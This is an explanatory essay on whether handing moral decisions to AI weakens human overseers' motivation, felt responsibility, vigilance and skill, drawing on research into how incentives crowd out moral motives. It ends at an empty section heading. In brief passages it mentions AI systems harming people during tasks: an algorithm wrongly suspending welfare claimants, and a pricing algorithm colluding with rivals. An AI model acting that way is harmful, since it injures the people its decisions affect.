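# Does Handing Moral Decisions to AI Weaken Human Moral Motivation and Skill?

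## What could people lose when they hand moral decisions to AI?

Organisations increasingly let AI systems make or recommend decisions that help or harm other people, such as who gets a job interview, who receives a benefit, and whom an agency accuses of fraud. These are moral decisions because they call for moral reasons as well as correct facts. A human overseer usually keeps the formal duty to check the system's output and the formal power to stop it. Researchers in several fields have asked how this arrangement affects the overseer. Economists draw on work on "crowding out", in which payments or fines weaken people's moral motives, and philosophers draw on older worries about responsibility and practical wisdom.

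Handing moral decisions to AI is becoming more common. The share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to surveys cited by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* In welfare offices, AI has sped up decisions but also led to unfair denials and false accusations of fraud (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*).

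A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office spent ten years judging suspected fraud herself. When a tip or an odd bank statement reached her, she read the file, rang the claimant and decided whether to stop the payments. One claimant had an undeclared deposit of £900, which her sister had lent her for a funeral, so the caseworker closed the case. Now an AI system scores every claim in the district and sends the caseworker forty flagged files a day. Payments on each flagged claim stop that evening unless she dismisses the flag.

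### Four things that can weaken separately

Her *moral motivation* is her willingness to make sacrifices for what she thinks is right, such as ringing a claimant after hours or telling a supervisor that a suspension is wrong. *Felt responsibility* is how much she regards a suspension as her own doing and duty. *Vigilance* is her sustained effort to find the system's mistakes. *Moral skill* is her learned ability to notice that the £900 might be a funeral loan, weigh a missed rent payment against a possible overpayment, and act on the answer.

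Any one of the four can decline while the others stay intact. Suppose the agency audits her checks, so she still opens every document. If only her motivation falls, she will still spot the funeral loans and think of the suspensions as hers, but she will no longer argue with a supervisor who wants the caseload down. A colleague might check as carefully and argue as hard as ever, yet feel that the computer is responsible when a family loses its rent money. Vigilance is probably the easiest to lose, since a reviewer can lose it without caring any less. After three hundred correct flags, even a conscientious and experienced reviewer skims the next one. A recruit who joined after the system arrived may care a great deal, feel responsible for every suspension and read each file to the last page, but lack the skill to spot a funeral loan because she has never had to ring anyone and ask about a deposit.

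Feeling responsible also differs from being blamed by others. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments on crashes that a semi-autonomous car and its driver both fail to prevent. Observers typically blame the driver most. So an overseer can be blamed for an outcome she didn't feel responsible for.

These losses may not show in the results. Suppose the caseworker, judging alone, wrongly suspended eight of every hundred honest claimants she investigated, and the system, with her clicking through, wrongly suspends four. Honest claimants do better on average, even if she now cares less, feels less responsible, checks less and knows less. Outside ethics, it is familiar for output to improve while ability weakens. In a trial summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly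 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better with the AI, then 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it.

Better performance can also come with less human responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight that uses drone crashes as its example, sets out two conditions for an overseer's moral responsibility: she must understand why the crash happens and how to prevent it, and she must have caused or contributed to it. Restricting what the overseer can do may make flights safer, but it may also cut the causal link between her actions and a crash, which weakens the reason for having a responsible human there.

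### Adviser, delegate, or system under review

How much of the decision the caseworker still makes depends on the AI's role. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, distinguish four roles through which machines can influence ethical conduct: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. The adviser and delegate roles matter most for the caseworker, along with AI under human review, which the paper does not list separately.

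When AI is an *adviser*, nothing happens until the human acts. The caseworker reads the file, sees a recommendation and makes up her own mind. Advice can still influence her judgment. Köbis and colleagues cite a large experiment in which AI advice and human advice equally increased people's willingness to break ethical rules for profit.

A *delegate* acts on its own toward a goal that somebody has set. The agency tells the system to cut overpayments by a tenth, and the system chooses whom to suspend. The human's moral work comes before any particular case, in deciding whether to hand the task over and in choosing the goal and the limits. People who delegate this way can cause harm without knowing it. In an example from the same review, a seller who uses a pricing algorithm may not know that it is coordinating with rivals' algorithms on a collusive price.

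The caseworker's arrangement is a *system under human review*. The AI's decision stands unless she interrupts it, so her remaining task is to detect errors and step in. Agreeing takes no effort, while disagreeing takes time and perhaps an awkward conversation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many verification requests may drift into approving by habit, and that a human may keep nominal authority while lacking any "moral connection to the result". Where the overseer lacks the time, information or power to change a decision, the oversight is nominal from the start.

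One of these roles can turn into another. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It was designed as a supporting tool, but she observes that it has frequently become a stand-alone one. The official description of a system is therefore a poor guide to what the human does. An experiment on one role may also have little bearing on another. If people set greedier goals when a machine will carry them out, that finding applies to managers who configure fraud systems much more than to the caseworkers who use them.

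### A passing response or a changed person

If researchers find that caseworkers with the AI system check less and speak up less, the system could be bringing out different motives in them, or it could be changing their motives in a way that carries over into other situations. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments on incentives, makes this distinction. Preferences are "state-dependent" when people have both generous and selfish motives and the situation brings out some of them. In one experiment the survey cites, fewer than a quarter of participants cheated on a test in a brightly lit room, while more than half cheated in a slightly dimmer one, although the dimness did nothing to hide them. Presumably the same people would have behaved better back in the bright room. Preferences are "endogenous" when experience changes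 how people form and update them, so that people carry the change into the next situation.

A week with the system down would test whether the caseworker has changed. If she goes back to phoning claimants, she was skimming files because she had forty a day and the machine was usually right. She has lost motivation if she doesn't bother to call, or skill if she no longer knows what to ask.

The difference affects the remedy, since an agency can fix a bad situation by redesigning it, while a changed person may need retraining or fresh practice. It matters less for the claimant, because even a temporary response lasts as long as the situation does, and the agency has no plan to switch the system off.

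To show even a temporary effect, researchers need a comparison group that handles similar files without the AI over the same period; otherwise a rising caseload or a new manager could explain the drop. To show a lasting effect, they also need to measure everyone before the AI is introduced, then take it away and measure again, preferably both immediately and weeks later. They should assign the AI at random, because people who choose to rely on it may have differed from the start.

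*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with much of this structure, using fraction problems. In the first trial, one randomly chosen group solved twelve problems with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. That group and a control group then attempted the same three problems unaided. The AI group got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the control group got 74% right and skipped 11%. Because participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability.

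But the comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who could not solve basic fractions, and such people in the AI group could pass the screening with the assistant's answers. In a second trial, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. So a badly matched comparison group can probably account for a good part of an alarming result. These tests also took place only minutes after the AI was removed, and participants had little at stake.

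A trial with caseworkers would need a separate measure for each possible loss. Researchers could measure vigilance by planting errors and logging which documents the caseworkers open. To test skill, they could give caseworkers hard files, ample time and an explicit instruction to look for problems, so that inattention could not explain a miss. To test motivation, they could see whether caseworkers give up something of their own, such as an hour after work, to correct a wrong. Felt responsibility is harder to measure, and researchers would have to rely largely on asking caseworkers about it.

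There is little evidence of this quality on moral matters. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and others have argued that automation can weaken people's moral skills by giving them less practice, but *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a literature made up mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews.

### Why it matters who bears the decision

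Moral motivation and skill matter in practice because legislators and companies count on human overseers to catch harms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) calls human oversight a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a case where a person did catch an error, drawing on an account by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly red-flagged her. In O'Neil's account, the error came to light only because "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to look. Policies of human review assume there will be enough people who are motivated to check and who look closely enough to find mistakes.

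The other reason would hold even if the machine never erred. Susienka argues that people are entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to someone simply as a human moral agent. When a decision will alter a person's life, this respect requires another moral agent to "bear the moral weight", that is, to endorse the judgement for this particular person, aware of how it will affect her. An AI system can produce the same verdict but cannot take on that responsibility, so in Susienka's view handing over the decision wrongs the person it concerns. She applies this above all where a role already creates duties, as between judge and defendant or doctor and patient, and a caseworker's role looks similar.

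She adds that habitual outsourcing also degrades the decision-makers, because they stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society and let their moral capacities wither. Unlike the claim about respect, this is partly a prediction, which experiments could support or undermine. She does not think the power to override is enough, since pressure to conform makes overrides unlikely. On her view, the caseworker's click would mean little if the caseworker did not feel the seriousness of the decision.

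A claimant may, however, care more about not being falsely accused than about having a human decide. If the system wrongly suspends four honest people in a hundred and the caseworker eight, insisting on the caseworker for the sake of claimants' dignity doubles their risk, which seems a poor way to respect them. Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision (accuracy, participation, the quality of reasoning and wider social effects) and finds none of them sufficient. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Human correction can also raise the overall error rate. In an example from Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and fallible reviewers give in.

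This reply works better for some kinds of decision than for others. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, grants that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, but thinks that using a robot judge would sacrifice reciprocity among citizens even if its sentences were less biased. Huq himself would keep machines away from morally charged judgements. Fraud cases involve both factual and moral questions. The better predictor should probably decide whether the £900 came from undeclared work, but whether to stop a family's payments while the agency finds out is a moral question.

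Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Involving a human raised the chance that they chose a system by about 27 percentage points, while cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants raised it by 28.5. If applicants wanted human appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when errors were more common, but they didn't. These results are averages over stated choices, but they suggest that many people would give up a good deal of accuracy to have a human involved.

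Welfare claimants lean the same way, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), UK participants in the study by Dong and colleagues averaged 45.4 when both were equally fast and accurate, and current claimants were more averse to AI than non-claimants. The study never offered an AI more accurate than the public servants, so it did not test the central trade-off. But Bonnefon and colleagues point to growing evidence that groups who fear biased human decisions may be the least averse to machine ones, and Susienka accepts that such people might reasonably choose an AI judge.

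Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some choices, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, leave a moral stain whatever one does, and that letting a machine make them can sometimes spare people a real burden. In those cases, feeling less responsible is not a loss. But most of the caseworker's files have a fact to find and a right answer to give.

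The accuracy objection seems only to limit the dignity argument, since a claimant who prefers the better predictor can hardly complain of getting it. It doesn't justify nominal oversight. When a reviewer signs off on files they no longer look at, the claimant has neither a human who bears the weight of the decision nor a human check on its accuracy.

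## How can payments, fines and controls weaken moral motives?

Most of what researchers know about how outside arrangements weaken moral motives comes from studies of money. The argument began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared how Britain and the United States collected blood for transfusion. British donors were unpaid, while the American system bought some of its blood. Titmuss argued, as Schwartz (1999) recounts in *Blood and altruism*, that more blood went to waste in America. He also argued that paying donors might shrink the supply, because people who would have given blood as a gift would stop giving it.

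Paying for blood was already a political issue in Britain. John Stewart, writing for History & Policy, describes a dispute in which Cooper and Culyer concluded that "payment for blood can be both sensible and humane". Titmuss persuaded few economists. Kenneth Arrow objected that he couldn't see why a commercial system should waste more blood. The philosopher Peter Singer replied in *Altruism and Commerce* that Titmuss had given a reason, namely that blood is perishable, so an efficient service needs a regular supply.

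That exchange didn't test the claim about motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that in 1970 there was little hard evidence that moral motives had much influence on behaviour, and even less that payment undermined them. Britain and America also differ in too many ways for a comparison of their blood services to settle the question. The book still prompted the United States to reorganise blood collection along voluntary lines, according to Healy's *Last Best Gifts*. Decades later, in a field experiment reported in Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, a payment of about $7 cut the share of female Swedish students willing to become donors from 52% to 30% and had no effect on men.

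### Rewards for solving puzzles

The behaviourists who dominated psychology in the 1960s expected a reward to increase a behaviour, and the behaviour to return to its old level once the reward stopped. Edward Deci thought it might fall below that level. He reported three small experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes them in detail.

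In the first experiment, 24 students assembled puzzle pieces into three-dimensional shapes over three sessions on different days. Midway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could do whatever they liked, such as read magazines, while Deci secretly timed how long they carried on with the puzzles. In the middle session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle solved. In the last session nobody was paid, and the students who had earned money spent much less of the break on puzzles than they had in the first session. The other students' puzzle time fell by less.

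Deci then paid a team of four headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the team barely got any faster, while an unpaid team kept improving. In the last experiment he gave praise instead of money, and the students stayed interested in the puzzles. He argued that people who earn money for an interesting activity come to see the money as why they do it, so they have less reason to continue without it. Praise, in his view, makes them feel competent and still lets them see the activity as their own choice.

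This evidence was thin. The first result was only marginally significant, the newspaper study compared eight people, and Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, raised several problems with the methods. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) did find the same basic effect of contingent rewards when they pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. But Deci measured *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, as puzzles are and duties often aren't. A caseworker who rings a worried claimant after hours probably isn't doing it for enjoyment. Deci's results apply to her only if people can also lose the sense of acting for their own reasons when those reasons are moral.

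### The day-care fines

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied something closer to a moral obligation. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and the contract with parents didn't cover what would happen if they came late, but when they did, a teacher had to stay behind with the child.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

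| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents arrived late more and more often in the first few weeks of the fine, until lateness settled at about twice its old level. It stayed there after the fine ended. The size of the fine may have mattered. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely arrived after half past four, so the 10-shekel fine was close to what a babysitter would have charged for the extra half hour.

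In the explanation that gave the paper its title, parents may at first have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness, which they shouldn't exploit. Once there was a fine, they may have felt they were buying a service and could use it as much as they liked without guilt. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

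In their other explanation, parents hadn't known what would happen to someone who was late too often. Perhaps the centre would eventually exclude the child. From the fine, they could infer that the owner had nothing worse in mind, so they gradually tested how late they could be, and they still remembered what they had learned after the fine was cancelled. This explanation doesn't involve moral motives, and it accounts for the last four weeks more neatly. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation, so crowding out may not explain its best-known example.

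In a related experiment in the same paper, the researchers paid students 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Students offered an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than students offered nothing extra. Nobody faced a penalty, so the students can't have done worse because they learned that the penalty was mild. But an IQ test isn't a moral task, so this experiment has the same limitation as Deci's.

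### When incentives and morals don't simply add up

These results cast doubt on an assumption that economists usually made without stating it, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call *separability*. It means that incentives and moral motives don't change each other's effects. If duty alone would get someone to work ten hours and a bonus alone would get them to work two, both together should get them to work twelve. A review in Boston Review of Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy* explains that, under this assumption, policymakers can appeal to self-interest without worrying about undermining ethical behaviour.

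Bowles and Polanía-Reyes replace this assumption with a model of a person who can bear a cost to help others:

u = φA − g(a) + a[s + λ0(1 + 1{s>0}λc + sλm)]

Suppose the caseworker's agency is thinking of paying her a bonus for staying after work to ring claimants.

- u is her utility, which she tries to make as large as possible.
- a is the number of hours she gives, and A is the total that everyone in the office gives.
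- φ is her own material gain from each hour that anyone gives.
- g(a) is what her hours cost her in tiredness and lost evenings. Each extra hour costs her more than the last.
- s is the bonus per hour.
- λ0 is the moral value she places on each hour when there is no bonus.
- 1{s>0} is a switch, equal to 1 if there is any bonus and 0 if there is none.
- λc is the *categorical* effect, the proportion by which the mere presence of a bonus changes her moral motivation.
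- λm is the *marginal* effect, the proportion by which each further unit of bonus changes it.

Negative values of λc and λm produce crowding out and positive values produce crowding in. If both are zero, separability holds. The caseworker keeps adding hours until the cost of one more equals what she gets from it:

g′(a) = φ + s + λ0(1 + 1{s>0}λc + sλm)

Suppose she gains nothing material from the calls, so φ = 0, and her costs are g(a) = a²/2, so one more hour costs her a. Let λ0 = 10, λc = −0.3 and λm = 0. Without a bonus, she gives 10 hours. A bonus of either 2 or 5 reduces her moral motivation from 10 to 7, so she gives 2 + 7 = 9 hours with the smaller bonus and 5 + 7 = 12 hours with the larger one.

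| Bonus per hour | Hours if separability held | Hours with categorical crowding out | Hours from a purely selfish colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 5 |

The small bonus reduces her hours because it removes 3 units of moral motivation and adds only 2 units of money. Any bonus above 3 increases her hours, but the bonus of 5 still crowds out moral motivation, since she would have given 15 hours if her sense of duty had stayed intact. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that when an incentive moves behaviour in the intended direction, researchers often wrongly conclude that nothing was crowded out.

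Averages can hide the loss too. If the caseworker and her selfish colleague both get a bonus of 2, their combined hours rise from 10 to 11, so the agency may think the scheme is working even though the caseworker, who cared, has cut her hours. The model implies that crowding out is largest among people with the strongest moral motives, and some experiments that measured those motives separately have found this.

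When incentives weaken moral motives, an agency may need larger incentives rather than smaller ones. An agency that wants 12 hours and assumes that a bonus won't affect moral motives (an assumption called separability) will offer a bonus of 2 and get only 9 hours, when it needs to offer 5 to get 12. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who finds that a treatment is weaker than expected and can either increase the dose or abandon the treatment. Titmuss's followers tended to see only the case for abandoning incentives.

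With marginal crowding out, a larger bonus does more damage to moral motivation. If λc = 0 and λm = −0.05, each unit of bonus adds one unit of self-interest and removes half a unit of moral motivation, so with a bonus of 5 she works 12.5 hours instead of the 15 she would work without crowding out. If λm = −0.12, each unit removes more motivation than it adds, and the same bonus reduces her hours from 10 to 9. In that case a small bonus does less harm than a large one, whereas the reverse is true with categorical crowding out.

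Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both effects from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala with 192 German students. The students contributed to a common pool, and in some conditions the largest contributor won a bonus. With no bonus, purely selfish students would have contributed 25 units each. The average was 37, so about 12 units came from something other than self-interest. The average was 38 with a bonus of 12 units and 53 with a bonus of 60.

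If separability held, each unit of bonus would have added 0.42 units of contribution. It added 0.31, so marginal crowding out reduced the bonus's effect by 26%. Extending the line between the two bonus conditions back towards zero gives a contribution of 34.55 for a tiny bonus, compared with the 37.04 that students gave with none. That gap is the categorical effect, and it equals 21% of the 12 units that students gave beyond the selfish amount when there was no bonus. These estimates are less reliable than they look, because they come from a straight line drawn through two averages. The drop under the high bonus is large even without that line. Selfish students would have contributed 50, and actual students gave only about 3 units more than that.

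### Why moral motives give way

The model uses the numbers λc and λm but doesn't explain why a bonus would make anyone care less. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four mechanisms.

Incentives can weaken moral motives by carrying *bad news*, because people infer from an incentive what the person imposing it is like. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, one student, the investor, could send money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Investors named the return they wanted, and some could also threaten a fine if they got less. Trustees returned less to investors who threatened the fine, and more to investors who could have threatened it but chose not to. Only a third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who did.

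The threat of a fine did the most damage when the investor demanded most of the gains. Almost half of the threatened trustees who faced such a demand sent nothing back and paid the fine. When the demand left the trustee with at least half, the threat made no significant difference. So trustees may have been reacting to greed more than to distrust. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that a selfish trustee might also prefer paying a fine to meeting a very expensive demand.

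Fines may also strengthen moral motives. In other experiments, members of a group could give up some of their own earnings to fine people who contributed little to a common pool. Those fined then contributed more, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that the punisher couldn't benefit. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suspect that being fined by someone with nothing to gain makes people ashamed, though they admit there is no direct evidence of this. Purely verbal disapproval also increased contributions, which fits their account because it took no money from the target.

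An incentive can also change what people think a situation calls for, even if they learn nothing about whoever imposed it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this *moral disengagement*. A team of anthropologists and economists ran two games in fifteen societies, from hunter-gatherers to factory workers. In one, a player received money and could share it with a passive recipient. In the other, an onlooker could pay to fine the giver for being stingy. Gifts were significantly larger under the threat of a fine in only two of the fifteen populations, and significantly smaller in four, even though the threat gave people a financial reason to share more. In Accra, Ghana, gifts were 30% smaller.

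In the simpler game, without fines, followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23% more than unaffiliated people. When fines were possible, that difference almost disappeared, and the giver's own economic needs had a much greater effect on the amount given. This is better evidence of moral disengagement than a fall in generosity alone, because it suggests that moral teachings stopped influencing the decision.

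An incentive can support moral motives when it comes with a moral message. In 2002 Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a substantial publicity campaign, and bag use fell by 94% within two weeks. The Haifa centres, by contrast, fined parents with hardly any explanation. Two experiments with Colombian villagers, both involving the economist Juan Camilo Cardenas, show a similar contrast. *The Devil is in the Details* (Kranton 2017) describes one in which villagers shared an imaginary forest and at first took far less from it than self-interest would suggest. When the researchers introduced fines for taking too much, the villagers took less for a few rounds, then steadily more, until they were taking the selfish amount. In the other experiment, the researchers announced the level of use that would be best for the group. A small fine then strengthened the villagers' restraint,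 and a larger one added almost nothing. The announcement may explain the difference, though the two studies were not designed to be compared.

*Control aversion* is the dislike of having someone else steer one's behaviour. Warneken and Tomasello studied children under two, who eagerly helped an adult get an out-of-reach object. After the researchers began rewarding them with a toy, the rate of helping fell by 40%. The toy gave the children little reason to think badly of the adult, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the reward turned a free act into compliance, though this is partly a guess about what toddlers feel. Controls that don't involve money, such as close supervision and arbitrary deadlines, can also put people off activities they enjoy. In a laboratory game by Falk and Kosfeld, workers did less when an employer imposed a minimum.

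Whether people feel controlled by an intervention depends on how it is introduced. Deci and Ryan (1987) argue in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* that outside events can either support people's choices or pressure them towards a particular result. Deci's praise seems to have supported choice, and sanctions that people choose for themselves can do so too. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, a mild sanction had no significant effect on Swiss students' contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the students had voted for it. The review in Boston Review criticises Bowles for giving this too little attention, because he treats citizens mainly as the targets of policies that others design.

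Bad news, disengagement and control aversion can all fade when the incentive ends. But incentives might also change which motives people learn. In Hwang and Bowles's model, onlookers can't tell whether someone paid for a generous act was generous or did it for the money, so they underestimate how common generosity is. Because people tend to adopt whatever seems common, fewer of them become generous. For the caseworker, λ0 itself would change. If working under the bonus reduced it from 10 to 8, she would give only 8 hours after the bonus ended.

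Falkinger and colleagues found a similar effect among 196 Swiss students. A scheme of rewards and penalties led the students to contribute almost exactly what self-interest predicts. After it ended, they contributed 26% less than students who had never experienced it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat this as only a clue, because an experiment lasting a few hours can't capture a process they compare to acquiring an accent. Over longer periods, learning might also make people more generous. In small-scale societies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, people from groups with more market trade made larger offers in a game about dividing money. Trade may have taught them to deal fairly with strangers, but societies that trade more also differ in other ways.

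Researchers can rarely isolate one mechanism in real cases. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes classify the day-care study as an example of learning because parents kept coming late after the fine ended, but they note that bad news, framing and control aversion could each have played a part. Kranton complains that most of this research shows that incentives make things worse, but that "the mechanism remains largely hidden". A day-care manager would need to know the mechanism to fix the problem. A notice about teachers staying late without pay might help if parents had come to think of lateness as something they could buy, but probably not if they had learned that nothing worse than a fine would happen.

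## How often does crowding out happen, and does it last?

Incentives and controls can weaken moral motives, but a few striking experiments aren't enough to show how often. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every economic experiment they could find that tested whether the effects of incentives and moral motives simply add up. They found fifty, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Incentives strengthened moral motives in 31% of the experiments and weakened them in the rest. Moral disengagement could explain the result in 49% of the experiments, bad news in 29%, control aversion in 25% and a change in what people learn in 18%. These figures overlap because many experiments fit several explanations.

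The count has no category for experiments in which incentives had no effect on moral motives. It seems more likely that such experiments were harder to publish or easier to overlook than that incentives nearly always interfere with moral motives in games like these.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that the count is weak evidence of how common these effects are in real economies. Players in the games decide whether to share money or contribute to a common pool, so they have moral motives that an incentive can weaken or strengthen. The results may apply to blood donation or community service, but we can learn little from them about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. Both crowding out and crowding in are therefore probably rarer in ordinary economic life than in the survey. Moral motives may matter in only some of a caseworker's tasks, since she may care a lot about a claimant's rent and not at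 all about filling in the right form.

People also act differently when they know researchers are watching. In one experiment, participants who said they had never given to charity gave 65% of their money to one. But behaviour in these games predicts some behaviour outside them. Fishermen in north-east Brazil catch shrimp in plastic traps and cut holes in the bottom so that young shrimp can escape. Each fisherman would earn most by cutting small holes while everyone else cut large ones. Fehr and Leibbrandt had the fishermen play a game about contributing to a common pool, and measured their patience. Those who were one standard deviation above average in both cooperation and patience cut holes about half a standard deviation larger than average. So the games measure a real disposition, but they can't show how often payments weaken it outside the laboratory.

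### Falk and Kosfeld's minimum

Most of those experiments used money. An overseer is more likely to face targets, checks and required steps than payments, so evidence about control matters at least as much. Falk and Kosfeld reported the best-known experiment on control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006).

The experimenters put Swiss students into pairs. One student, the agent, played a role like an employee's and chose how much to produce. Production cost the agent money and benefited the other student, the principal, so the agent earned most by producing nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to leave the choice entirely open or impose a minimum, which the experimenters had set at a low, medium or high level.

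With a low or medium minimum, agents produced less than when the principal left them free. If all agents were selfish, a principal should always impose the minimum, because agents would produce nothing without it. At all three levels, more than half of the agents who faced a minimum did only what it required. Most principals seem to have expected the drop in production, since fewer than a third imposed the low or medium minimum. Those who imposed the low one earned about half as much as principals who left their agents free, and those who imposed the medium one earned about a third less.

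Most agents who reacted badly said afterwards that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. They were right about the distrust, because the principals who imposed a minimum had expected much less of them.

A minimum still makes selfish people contribute something. Suppose the minimum is 10 units, and that without it half of the agents would give nothing and the other half would give 30, for an average of 15. If the generous agents resent the minimum so much that they drop to 10, the average falls to 10. If they drop only to 24, the average rises to 17, even though they give a fifth less than before.

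Later results look more like the second case. Four repetitions of the low and medium versions, published in 2012 with 476 participants in total, largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefits.

The participants in the repetitions also answered Falk and Kosfeld's questions about how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, and their answers resembled the original ones. To find out why people's answers were more negative than their behaviour, the researchers ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. One possible reason is that generosity costs nothing when no money is at stake, so agents who are left free promise more, which leaves more room for control to reduce what they offer. Staff who are asked how they would react to a new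 control will therefore probably overstate the harm it does to their work.

But control may mainly harm the performance of the most motivated workers. Herz and Zihlmann (2024) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and first paid them a flat wage to extract information from 20 pictures. They then introduced a control. The performance of the workers with the most intrinsic motivation fell further than that of less motivated workers. A control that would backfire with dedicated workers could therefore still benefit an employer whose workers are mostly indifferent.

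### Replications and pooled results

Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, reported crowding out among donors. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully repeated the study in 2024 as part of a project on whether online experiments replicate, which makes it less likely that the result is a fluke. But giving to charity is close to a purely moral act, so it is also where one would most expect to find crowding out.

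Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test in *Financial Incentives and Performance*. They pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of whether money improves performance, measured by outcomes such as school grades, work output and blood donations. They also corrected for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals favour results that are intuitive and statistically significant.

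A noisy study needs a large effect to reach significance, so if insignificant results tend to go unpublished, the noisiest published studies will report the largest effects. To correct for this, Cala and colleagues fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error, which measures how noisy the estimate is. The slope shows how strong the bias is, and the line's value at a standard error of zero gives the average effect without the bias.

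In field experiments, the corrected effect of incentives was zero or tiny for every kind of task and reward. In laboratory experiments, incentives and performance were only weakly correlated (0.07). Several other methods, including some that don't assume a linear relationship, gave similar results.

Crowding out could produce this result if the money gave people a reason to work harder but took away one they already had. In theory, though, this should happen on tasks people enjoy. On dull tasks, people have little intrinsic motivation to lose, so pay should simply help. Cala and colleagues found almost no effect on either kind of task. They suggest that rewards may distract people from the work, or that poor measurement may have hidden real effects. Their data cover performance rather than motives, so we can't tell from them whether the payments destroyed people's motivation or hardly affected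 it.

For moral acts in particular, incentives work better in field studies than in laboratory studies. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, notes that surveys and laboratory experiments often found that payment discouraged people from giving blood. In the field, T-shirts, gift cards and time off work increased donations without attracting a larger share of unsuitable donors. The review's explanation is that people in surveys and laboratories know they are being studied and want to look or feel unselfish. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Haifa study took place at real daycare centers, and parents still came late twice as often after fines were introduced.

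Incentives can also change where people give, or what they give, without changing how generous they are. When some Red Cross blood drives in Ohio offered rewards, part of the increase in donations came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive. Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, found a similar shift when plasma donors received an extra thank-you coupon. Plasma donations rose by 7.1% a month over six months, while blood donations at the same organisation's centres fell by 3.3%. Anyone who looked only at the blood donations might have thought the coupon had made people less generous.

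### After the incentive ends

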